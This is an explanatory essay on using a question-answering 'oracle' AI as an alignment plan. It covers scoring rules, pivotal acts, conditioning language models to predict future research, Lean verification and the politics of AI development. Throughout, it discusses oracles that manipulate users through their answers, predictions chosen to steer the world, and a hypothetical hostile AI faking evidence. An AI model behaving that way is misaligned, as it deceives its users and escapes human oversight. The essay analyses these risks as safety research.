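# Oracle AI as an alignment plan, and the risk that its predictions steer the world

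## What is an oracle AI, and what is the plan to use one?

An oracle AI is an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. Researchers who fear that very capable AI could escape human control have discussed oracles since at least the early 2010s, because a system that only answers questions looks safer than one that acts. Some of them see an oracle as a way to solve the whole problem. They propose that a careful group build a powerful oracle before anyone builds a dangerous AI of another kind, and then use its answers to make sure that nobody does.

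An oracle is usually contrasted with an agent, an AI system that selects actions to bring about outcomes. Suppose a city's health department asks both how to cut deaths from influenza next winter. The oracle returns text, which might estimate how many people will die if nothing changes and how many if the city vaccinates schoolchildren in October. Officials then decide what to do. The agent tries to cut the deaths itself, and no person chooses the steps it takes. It might order vaccine, book school halls and write to parents, and if the parents ignore the letters, it will look for something that works better.

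The difference matters most when the system has misunderstood the request. The forum post *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to "prevent human suffering", which might come up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that ranks the first plan higher carries it out, but if the system can only display its plans, a person can read them before anyone acts on them.

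This definition restricts the system's outputs but not its internal workings. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle as an agent whose designers allow it only to answer questions, and they expect most such oracles to be motivated to manipulate users through their answers. Other researchers hope for a predictor with no goals. Both kinds of system fit the definition, and much of the disagreement about oracles comes from people picturing different ones.

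### Training a predictor and grading a probability

A modern predictor is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers show it part of a record, such as the first half of a sentence, and the network assigns probabilities to what might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with what did come next, computes a penalty, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, the network predicts well, at least on material that resembles its training data. Pre-training, the first stage of training a large language model, works this way on text.

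Developers need to choose the penalty formula with some care, because a single outcome cannot show that a probability was right. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. Developers therefore want a proper scoring rule, which is a formula for grading probabilities under which honest reporting gives the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome.

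The best-known example is the quadratic or Brier score. Write *q* for the reported probability, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty is (*x* − *q*)². Now take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is *p*. The penalty this forecaster expects is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only *q*, and the right-hand side is smallest when *q* equals *p*. With *p* at 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.25 and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. Other reasonable-looking formulas can reward overconfidence. If the penalty were the gap between *x* and *q*, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for an honest report and only 0.30 for a false claim of certainty. Pre-training normally uses a logarithmic penalty, which is also proper.

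The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the penalty that even a perfectly honest forecaster incurs. It is largest when the event is as uncertain as a coin toss and zero when the outcome is certain. A weather forecaster cannot reduce it, because a forecast does not affect the weather.

### Where the idea comes from

*Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first long treatment was *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012). Making a superintelligent system safe in general had proved considerably harder than expected, so they asked whether an AI that only answered questions would be more manageable. They found that it still presented "considerable challenges", including physical containment and the possibility that the oracle would talk its keepers into something. A related paper, *Risks and mitigation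 strategies for Oracle AI*, concludes that oracles are not particularly safe, because people can fall into traps or become dependent on them, but that they are strictly safer than AIs that are free to act as they choose.

In the same year Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for overlooking a simpler possibility. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument at length. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick anybody into taking it. He called such software a "tool". A tool and an agent share their first step, which is to calculate the action that would maximise some quantity given a fixed set of data. They part at the next step, where the tool summarises the calculation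 for the user and the agent executes the action. Karnofsky did not regard his tools as oracles, since he took the literature on oracles to mean an agent trapped in a box, or else an agent carefully built to wish to be helpful. By the definition above, a tool that only displays its results is an oracle, one that has no wishes. (The idea was slightly older than the essay: *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces "tool mode" to July 2011, when Karnofsky discussed an exchange he had had with Jaan Tallinn that May.)

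Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disagreed. He had already argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, since it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick a good answer out of an enormous number of bad ones. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, he added that "just show the user a plan" sounds harmless only because it is in English. Someone has to turn it into a formula for the machine to optimise, and one such as "bring the user's beliefs into line with reality" can go wrong in its own ways. Karnofsky countered the earlier argument by saying that ordinary software already does a lot of powerful searching without anything like a drive. Neither side could test its view on a general AI, because none existed.

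Language models gave the dispute a concrete case. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) drew on a 2022 argument that people can steer a predictor towards many different ends, and proposed treating a pre-trained language model as a predictive model of the world. They compare its training text to the output of a camera. Some events in the world leave traces on the internet, and the model learns to predict those traces. A prompt then sets a condition for the prediction. For example, a user could supply the record of a researcher starting a project and have the model predict what a record from one year later would show. They present this as one of several hypotheses about what goes on inside such models, and are unsure how well it fits models trained further on human feedback, as commercial chatbots are.

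The most developed current version is Scientist AI, a design for a non-agentic predictor from a group around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a system that explains the world from observations and never pursues goals in it. Work on the design continues at LawZero, a research organisation that Bengio leads. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts LawZero's approach with that of earlier authors, who tried to contain a finished superintelligence. LawZero instead wants to train the system so that it is very unlikely to form preferences at all. The 2025 proposal lists scientific research, help with building safer superintelligence, and service as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AIs as intended uses. *AI Safety*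 (2026) makes the guardrail the main use. The predictor would estimate what would follow if, for example, an AI agent installed a software patch, and explicit safety rules would determine whether the agent may go ahead.

### The pivotal act and the steps of the plan

A safe oracle does not by itself make the world safe, because another team may still build an unsafe agent a few months later. The plan therefore aims at a pivotal act, an action that decisively and lastingly reduces the danger that someone builds catastrophically unsafe AI. This standard is deliberately high, so a machine that only verified mathematical proofs would not meet it, even though it might be perfectly safe and useful to mathematicians. Some people reject the aim of a pivotal act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to getting all of it from one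 act by a single person, institution or AI.

Two texts state the plan fairly directly. Hudson and Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, open with the hope that an oracle could be powerful enough to produce a pivotal act and still be easier to align, that is, to build so that it does what its makers intend. *An AI-in-a-box success model* (2022) goes into more practical detail, in a spirit of making the best of a bad position. Put together, the steps are these:

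1. Build a predictor strong enough to answer questions that human experts cannot.
2. Restrict it to answers. *An AI-in-a-box success model* suggests isolated hardware, very short outputs, frequent restarts from a fresh copy, and as little information as possible about the people who read the answers.
3. Ask questions whose answers would make a pivotal act possible.
4. Check each answer before relying on it.
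5. Let humans act on what they have learned.

In the third step, humans make the long-term plan, break it into parts, and ask the AI narrow technical questions whose answers they can test quickly and without irreversible commitments. They don't ask it how to save the world, because a system rewarded for pleasing answers might return a plan that looks good and fails. *An AI-in-a-box success model* gives an example that it calls stupid, in which the operators want to earn 100 billion dollars, find out who is working on general AI, and pay those people to stop. They ask for a simple algorithm that predicts short-term share prices, and within days of trading they know whether it works. They also ask for undiscovered flaws in computer software, which they try on a test machine. With the money and the flaws, they build an intelligence agency far larger than any in existence. The post doesn't explain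 how to make the researchers stop, which it says "may well be the hardest part".

In this example, checking can expose a bad trading algorithm by showing that it loses money. But the oracle's contribution is limited, because the decisive step in the story is political.

### Why prediction might be easier to align, and what the plan assumes

The main reason for hope is that prediction is a simple target. A predictor needs only to give each possible outcome the right probability, whereas an agent acting in the world needs goals that closely fit human values, which nobody knows how to write down. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this simplicity makes the "inner alignment" problem for predictive models the easiest they know of. Inner alignment means getting a system to pursue the objective used in training rather than some other objective that happened to score well during training. They assume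 their predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never shapes an early answer to make later ones easier.

The LessWrong dialogue *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* argues that Hitler and Gandhi would want very different things from an all-purpose AI, yet could both order an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. Readers objected that this moves part of the difficulty to the questions. One imagined a manufacturer who asks how to make paperclips and receives the design of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Another doubted that "accurately" is as simple as it looks. These objections weaken the claim but don't overturn it, because people can read a bad design and reject it, a chance they don't have once an AI has taken a bad action. How much that chance is worth depends on whether they can recognise a bad design,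 which gets harder as the oracle gets better.

The central worry is that an oracle rewarded for accuracy may come to choose its predictions for their effects on the world. People act on predictions, so the oracle could, for instance, favor ones that make events easier to predict. It would then be steering the world through its answers, which its builders hoped to avoid by not building an agent.

The plan rests on at least five premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

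- Developers can build a predictor of the necessary strength without producing a goal-seeking agent inside it. *An AI-in-a-box success model* doubts this, and prefers an agent that cares only about its reward for the current question.
- Answers are enough. There must be questions whose answers would let people carry out a pivotal act with the means they have.
- People can tell good answers from bad ones, by testing them or by having sound reasons to trust the system that gave them.
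- The builders finish in time, and whoever holds the oracle uses it for this purpose. Rivals must not release something dangerous first, or obtain an oracle and ask it for something worse.
- The oracle takes no account of the effects of a prediction when it chooses what to predict. Hudson and Treutlein call such an oracle "consequence-blind". They think it unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to structure training that would make it more likely.

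## Could predictions alone be enough for a pivotal act?

A group that has built a safe oracle still has to decide what to ask it. The group could ask for forecasts of different policies' effects, designs for new technology, or the research that capable people would write if they had years to work on a problem. The answers have to be powerful enough to matter, and someone has to be able to tell good answers from bad ones.

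### Forecasts of policies

Suppose a government wants to stop dangerous AI projects and is choosing between a licensing law, a treaty and limits on the sale of computer chips. It could ask the oracle what would follow from each and adopt the most promising one. (Forecasts like these can also influence the decision they are meant to inform, which raises difficulties of its own.)

A predictor trained on records learns to predict what future records will show, which may not match what happens. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and others, illustrates this with a diamond in a vault, and Hubinger and colleagues reuse the example. Developers train a predictor on the output of a security camera. In one possible future, the diamond stays where it is. In another, a thief steals it and puts a screen in front of the camera so that the picture doesn't change. The predictor's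 forecast is the same in both cases. It may well contain the information that a thief is coming, because it needs some model of the vault to predict the camera's output, but its forecasts don't reveal this. Researchers call such information latent knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues treat extracting it as an unsolved problem and look for uses of a predictor that would be safe without a solution.

Choosing policies is probably not one of those uses. If planners always choose the action whose forecast shows the most happy people, they may choose one that only makes people look happy on camera. In AI policy, the measure might be the number of dangerous training runs that inspectors report. A law could score well by stopping those runs or by driving them into hiding. Officials comparing three laws can consider this risk for each one themselves, but a computer that searches millions of possible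 laws for the best forecast is much more likely to find one that keeps runs hidden from inspectors.

### Designs for technology

People can build a design and see whether it works. *An AI-in-a-box success model* relies on this, and its trading example shows how quick a test can be. If an algorithm makes 1,000 short trades across 50 markets in a day and 550 of them turn a profit, luck is a poor explanation, because a result that good would come up less than once in a thousand days if each trade were an independent coin toss. The operators also withhold the oracle's reward until they have run the test, so the oracle gets no reward for an answer that only sounds good.

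However, a test covers only what the testers thought to measure. New security software can do its job and still contain a flaw that someone later exploits. Having components that work also doesn't give the operators a strategy. For strategic advice, the post suggests a different kind of oracle, one that need not be friendly but strongly prefers that its operators stay in power rather than lose control to another AI. The post doesn't identify a goal that would produce this preference. It also predicts that such an oracle would try to manipulate people whenever it has little to lose by trying, which makes it a questionable strategic adviser.

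### Research that nobody has written yet

Hubinger and colleagues focus on a more ambitious use. They would have a language model predict the results of alignment research done by people, so that today's researchers could read work that would otherwise take years to appear.

The prompt sets the condition, and the model has to infer what situation most probably produced those words. Hubinger and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When they gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, then continued with generalities. This was a reasonable prediction, because a document with that title would not have contained a solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the heading, after the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to solve the problem in full. The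 sample contained no solution, and Hubinger and colleagues note that they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at one or only its best guess at how such a report would sound.

Users could narrow down the situation by adding evidence to the prompt, such as detailed reviews by other experts, signed statements from researchers who had checked the work, and signs that the post was not an April Fools' joke. If developers labelled every training document with its date and web address, users could ask for a post dated 2050 on a particular research forum.

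It is less clear whether a model would believe such a date. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model to judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted under an earlier date. They tentatively concluded that it treated writing from the future as fiction. As one remedy, they suggest training on documents in date order, so that the model always has to predict later text from earlier text. These trials were informal and used models that are weak by current standards, so they illustrate the method but don't show what a current model would do.

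### When the likeliest author is an AI

The main hazard of this method is that the model may treat the imagined text as the work of an AI. In another trial, a GPT-3.5 model produced a bland article on the future of AI that ended with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." Hubinger and colleagues note that further training on human feedback may have biased the model towards calling itself an AI. But the attribution was reasonable, since AI systems had already written many such articles.

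The better a text is, the more sensible it becomes for a predictor to attribute it to an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990, almost certainly played by two exceptional people, with one in 2022, almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, if a user asks for a brilliant solution to the alignment problem, the likeliest author may be a very capable AI, and nothing guarantees that this AI is safe. It might have published the "solution" to manipulate its readers. An accurate predictor would then reproduce the manipulative text as well as it could, without having any hostile aim.

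The predictor doesn't need to be superintelligent for this to go wrong. Even a human researcher would be a bad source of advice if they were trying as hard as possible to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. The training data also doesn't have to contain text by a hostile AI, because the predictor only needs to assign some probability to one existing.

A little arithmetic shows why more demanding requests are more dangerous. Let *m* be the probability, before anyone writes a prompt, that the predictor gives to a hostile AI already existing and being able to fake any evidence it likes. Let *h* be the probability that people would produce the requested text if there were no such AI. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a hostile AI which knew what users would ask for could arrange for the text to appear, so its probability of producing the text is close to 1. The probability that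 the AI is the author, given that the text exists, is then

*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*h*).

If *m* is one in a thousand and the user asks for a decent paper that people had a one in ten chance of writing, the probability of a hostile author is about 1 percent. It rises to 50 percent if people had a one in a thousand chance, and to 91 percent if they had a one in ten thousand chance. These numbers are only illustrative, and *m* is smaller if the AI would be less thorough. But the probability of a hostile author still rises as people become less likely to fulfil the request, as long as the request remains easy for the AI.

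Giving the imagined researchers more time helps only partly. They are more likely to solve a hard problem in twenty years than in one, so *h* goes up, but other people also have twenty years to build a dangerous AI. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, without further precautions, predicting future research is safe only if the future was going to be safe anyway, in which case the predictor has not reduced the danger.

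One precaution is to describe a world in which AI development has stalled, for example because a disaster destroyed the factories that make chips, or even because of a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survived. But a prompt can only supply evidence of this, such as a news report about the ruined factories. It cannot ensure that no powerful AI exists, and a hostile AI could have faked the report. Such prompts can reduce the risk from AIs that somebody might build later, but they cannot bring the total risk below *m*.

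Users could also split the research into short pieces and run many predictions in parallel, each covering a brief period in which a new AI is unlikely to appear. They could not safely feed the results of one run into the next, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight would suggest that an AI wrote it. More runs also increase the risk of failure. If each run independently has a 1 in 500 chance of imitating a hostile AI, users should expect about one such imitation in every 500 runs.

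The last precaution is to make less ambitious requests. Hubinger and colleagues think careful prompts might safely produce work as good as the best conceivable group of humans could do, but no better. They advise users never to ask for more than the model can deliver, because doing so adds danger without improving the answer. Under this plan, a pivotal act would therefore have to come from work that enough outstanding people could have done with enough time.

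### Two arguments that no safe answer is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that anything so modest could be pivotal. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, which *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes, he argues that nobody has named a "pivotal weak act" because none exists. Such an act would have to be weak enough for an AI to do safely, strong enough to stop every other AI from destroying the world a year later, and impossible for people today without AI. His example of a strong act is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. This would stop a rival laboratory, whereas having a language model post scientifically literate arguments on social media would not.

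Yudkowsky supports the claim partly by pointing to the absence of examples and partly by arguing that it takes a great deal of power to prevent everyone in the world from building something. An oracle complicates this because it outputs only text, and the people who use the text supply the power. But if an answer enables people to do something as drastic as disabling the world's chips, a hidden flaw in that answer could do equally drastic harm. So the oracle escapes Yudkowsky's dilemma only to the extent that people can check what they are about to do.

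Other sceptics argue that nobody can write down in advance what to do in every case, because the world is too large and unpredictable. Even in chess, nobody can list all the right moves before the game starts. A player could look for a line that leaves the opponent hardly any choice, but if each of 40 replies is 98 percent predictable, the whole line holds up only about 45 percent of the time. A chess program deals with this by recalculating after each move. Likewise, someone running a programme of biological experiments has to make sense of surprising results as they come in, because a document that covered every possible result would be impossibly long.

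On this view, an oracle can respond to a hard enough request in only a few ways. It may find no plan, or run out of time. It may propose a plan whose main step is to build and run a system that reasons in real time, in which case the whole problem is making that system safe. Or it may ask its users to report back constantly and carry out one small step after another without understanding why, which in practice makes the oracle an agent acting through them. The sceptics add that most plans likely to succeed at a hard task, such as curing cancer, involve pursuing an outcome flexibly and acquiring resources along the way, so filtering for plans that look reasonable would not remove the danger.

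This is a good argument against asking for one grand plan. It is weaker against the plan in *An AI-in-a-box success model*, where people do the real-time reasoning and can revise the strategy as events unfold. But the project can then move only as fast as people can think and check. One proponent of the argument concedes that enough fast trial and error might cure cancer without a real-time reasoner, but knows of no pivotal act that looks as easy.

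### Answers that people can check

Formal proofs are the best case for the oracle on both counts. A proof doesn't need to contain a reasoner that adapts to events, because mathematics doesn't react to it. Readers also don't have to trust its author. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer checks each step, so even a hostile AI can't get a false theorem accepted unless the checker has a flaw.

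OpenAI has provided a large test of this in practice. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. The system was not the kind of oracle the plan requires. OpenAI said, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Still, outsiders received text and had to decide whether to believe it.

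Only about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came with a computer-checked version in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data. The company withdrew three of them a day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and therefore a construction that two others used. OpenAI revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The same article reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

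Human review had hardly begun when OpenAI released the manuscripts. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians said its involvement did not validate the results, although Engadget wrote that the group had confirmed them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He would treat OpenAI's account of how the model found the results as unverified until others can run the model.

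OpenAI has also done better on a smaller scale. Its earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came with a Lean certificate for each argument. The difficulty in October was volume, and an oracle that people consult on thousands of questions would have the same problem.

Lean can accept a complete proof even when the written argument it was meant to translate is faulty. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, studied how AI systems translate written proofs into Lean. One of their examples is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. Somebody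 who saw only that the code had passed would have concluded that the faulty argument was sound.

They found a less elementary mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI had published that proof in September, a month before the 722 manuscripts. One lemma in the paper states a bound that uses four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but does not guarantee the written argument, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI accepts its models may have produced two different proofs.

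The mismatch matters more for alignment than for fluids. People can often use a theorem knowing only that it is true, but those who want to build a safe AI from an oracle's research need to understand the argument, since they will apply it to systems that the theorem doesn't mention. They also need a statement worth proving in the first place. Lean can confirm that a program meets a written specification, but nobody has a specification for "this AI will not harm people". Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about machine-checkable proofs for much the same reason, since people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI. They also expect any checking procedure to have weak points, especially if people read the output.

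The mathematical results refute the general sceptical claim that an answer beyond the reach of most experts must be either unsafe to accept or dependent on a real-time reasoner. They do not refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim, because none of these theorems would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. So far, the answers that are easiest to check have been far from pivotal.

The manuscripts also create a problem for anyone who wants to predict human research, because they are now on the internet, where developers collect training text. A model trained on them could reasonably infer that a sudden run of deep proofs came from an AI, the inference that Hubinger and colleagues feared.

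### Whether anyone should intend a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that an act strong enough to be pivotal is not safe, and concludes that no single group should attempt one. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that planning such an act causes problems long before anyone carries it out. If a laboratory is known to plan on destroying the world's GPUs, other laboratories will fear that it will cause a catastrophe by mistake, and they will rush to carry out their own pivotal act first. The laboratory also has to hire people willing to break property law and cross national borders for what they regard as the greater good. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might one day leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

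Critch still wants the outcome of a pivotal act, but he proposes that many institutions bring it about in pieces, which he calls a pivotal process. In his example, the internet becomes far more secure and gains a network of devices that can disable computers running rogue AI by electromagnetic pulse. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed separate parts, each within its own jurisdiction. He expects a process to alarm people less than an act would and to change the world gradually, though he doesn't claim that humanity will manage the coordination.

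Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's example sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked who would operate the devices and monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia while its own hardware was in the United States. These are fair questions, and Critch's post doesn't answer them. They show that his example would need a great deal of force or agreement, though other distributed outcomes might not.

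Some critics would abandon the idea of a pivotal act. They compare AI with a nuclear power plant, which many overlapping protections keep safe, rather than one heroic intervention. Defenders answer that partial measures can accumulate without ever ending the danger, and that people who use the concept have to say how the danger ends.

What an oracle has to provide depends on whether the plan is a single pivotal act or a process. For a pivotal act, it has to supply something decisive, and its owners have to trust it before outsiders can examine it. In a process, it could supply smaller things that many parties check for themselves, such as repairs to insecure software, so the plan wouldn't depend on any single answer. These smaller contributions are much closer to what people can verify today. But a process gives up the plan's original attraction, which was that one careful group could act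 alone and before its rivals.

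## Why does the plan depend on who controls AI development?

Whether one group acts alone or many share the work, someone has to choose to build an oracle instead of an agent that would earn more and work faster. A company in a close race has strong reasons to choose the agent. A project whose leaders put safety first could accept lower earnings and slower work, as long as nobody overtook it in the meantime. This reasoning suggests that an oracle is feasible if the people who control the leading project put safety first, but it covers only whether they would be willing to build one and have enough time. The project could still fail because its oracle was unsafe or its answers were too weak.

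### What an oracle costs

A human has to read each of an oracle's answers and act on it, which slows the whole process. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains this limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes up a share *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. For example, if a human supervisor accounts for half of a trading program's delay, a faster AI can at most double the program's speed.

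The disadvantage of having people check the oracle's answers grows as the AI improves. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to check an answer. If the oracle also takes an hour to produce it, removing the analyst doubles the speed. If the oracle takes a minute, removing the analyst makes the process 61 times as fast.

The precautions also limit what the oracle can do. Owners who ask only modest, testable questions and accept only short answers have to do most of a long project themselves. Customers will pay less for an oracle used this way because, as Branwen puts it, people want to be at their destination rather than get good advice about a route.

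A cautious developer may also have to give up useful training signals. Companies usually improve a pre-trained model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a high score. Hubinger and colleagues warn that it is very hard to tell whether the result is still a predictor or has become an agent pursuing the score. A model that predicts human text needs some machinery for representing how people pursue goals, and further training could lead the model to use that machinery to pursue goals of its own. Even methods designed for oracles have drawbacks. Hudson and Treutlein discuss training only on answers that stay hidden until the outcome is known, which is slow and expensive and wastes some of what developers could have learned.

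YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that took account of the later effects of its recommendations. Branwen cites a 2019 talk in which the lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, because the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". A company committed to pure prediction would have avoided the kind of steering that makes oracles dangerous, but it would also have given up that improvement.

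Competition could produce steering that nobody intended. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition among the pressures that might select for predictors that influence outcomes. If customers stay with whichever forecaster has the best record, a forecaster whose predictions help cause the outcomes they predict has an advantage.

### How tools become agents

Branwen argues that people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful and become more intelligent. The history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, illustrates the pressure to remove the human. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among the computers' suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

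One argument that agents will be more intelligent than tools is that they can seek out the most informative data, run experiments and discover the consequences of their mistakes. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen also argues that an agent with enough experience should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act.

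Many of the "actions" on Branwen's list take place inside the computer, such as choosing which part of a question to examine or how long to think about it. An oracle can do these things because the definition restricts only an oracle's outputs. It could also practise mathematics against a proof checker, much as AlphaGo practised Go. An oracle is at a greater disadvantage in medicine or politics, where learning by trial means acting on the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler disagreed with the economic half of the argument and predicted that narrow tools would win out despite the benefits of agency.

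Making an oracle part of an agent takes very little programming. Suppose a company wants more visitors to its website. A short program sends the oracle a record of everything the company has tried and asks which command would be most likely to attract more visitors. The program runs the oracle's answer as a command, adds the result to the record and asks again. Every answer is still only a prediction, but the combined system is an agent because it selects actions to bring about an outcome.

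A contributor to *AGI isn't just a technology*, a forum discussion, recalls that in 2020 it took only a few weeks for someone to connect OpenAI's text predictor to a command line and try to make it autonomous. The idea of giving an oracle a more active role could also come from its own answers. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when a user asks for the most effective plan, the AI is itself a resource the user can draw on, so the best plan may be to give it more to do.

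Such a loop may be less dangerous than an agent with its own goals, which adapts its outputs to achieve them even when people try to stop it. An ideal oracle's answers depend only on what is true, regardless of how people use them. But if developers then train the combined system on how often it succeeds, they reward answers for their effects, and the system starts to become more like such an agent.

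Steve Byrnes replied to Branwen in a forum post that he has since said no longer reflects his thinking. He argued that every safe design will face a more powerful and less safe competitor, because a restrained agent is less effective than an unrestrained one. He concluded that society will have to agree to stop somewhere and might as well stop at oracles. A rule that advanced AI may do nothing except "output pixels onto a screen" is simple, he argued, and inspectors have at least a chance of verifying compliance. Byrnes also thought that a rogue employee would find it harder to turn an oracle into an unrestrained agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent.

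The argument about stopping somewhere is good, but it implies that the plan needs control over what other people build. The argument about rogue employees looks weaker because the connecting program can be so short. One commenter also doubted that the rule would keep people in charge, since everyone could obey it while the oracle in effect made the decisions. Officials may follow a computer's recommendations to avoid blame, and soldiers who trust a robot to locate snipers may fire wherever it points.

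### One laboratory, one government or an international agreement

A cautious laboratory working alone needs a lead that covers the extra time it takes to build an oracle rather than an agent, plus the time to question it, check its answers, and carry out the pivotal act. Some researchers ask whether a group that has the only oracle for six months could save the world. If the safer design takes up two of those months and checking takes three, one month is left for the act.

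Even a six-month lead may be optimistic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The leading American laboratory's lead over its closest rival can't be longer than that, and the closest rival may well be another American company. Theft of the model, a change of management or impatient investors could end the lead sooner. The plan itself could also end it if it became known, because other laboratories would fear what the leading laboratory meant to do, as *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* warns.

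A developer with the only oracle also avoids a technical problem. Hudson and Treutlein describe two laboratories whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast, but accounts for people reading the other's. Self-fulfilling predictions can then return despite that assumption.

A government project could operate without revenue and order domestic competitors to stop. Its lead would then be the country's lead over foreign rivals, which Scher and colleagues estimate at only about six months for the United States. An election, a war or a foreign breakthrough could end that lead. Governments also have military reasons to want agents, because enemies can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, and air combat is already close to the limits of human reaction time. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post on what happens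 after somebody builds a controllable AI, predicts that governments would be more willing than companies to attempt a pivotal act, but also more likely to start a nuclear war by doing so.

An international agreement could provide much more time. Scher and colleagues think that a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would hold only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. With global enforcement, they hope to delay superintelligence for decades if necessary. Their draft forbids training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Inspectors would also monitor any site with more computing power than 16 H100 AI chips.

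These limits would stop large predictors as well as large agents. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limits allow, so an oracle strong enough for the plan would almost certainly need an exemption. *Taking control* (2023) suggests an arrangement that could provide one, in which a single multinational laboratory develops advanced AI and everyone else faces limits on computation.

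Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how such a deal might end. It summarises a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China put AI chips in data centres that both sides can inspect. The forecasters think inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. The deal might collapse earlier for political reasons. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Cheating would also become easier as chips and algorithms improved, until a small hidden computer was enough.

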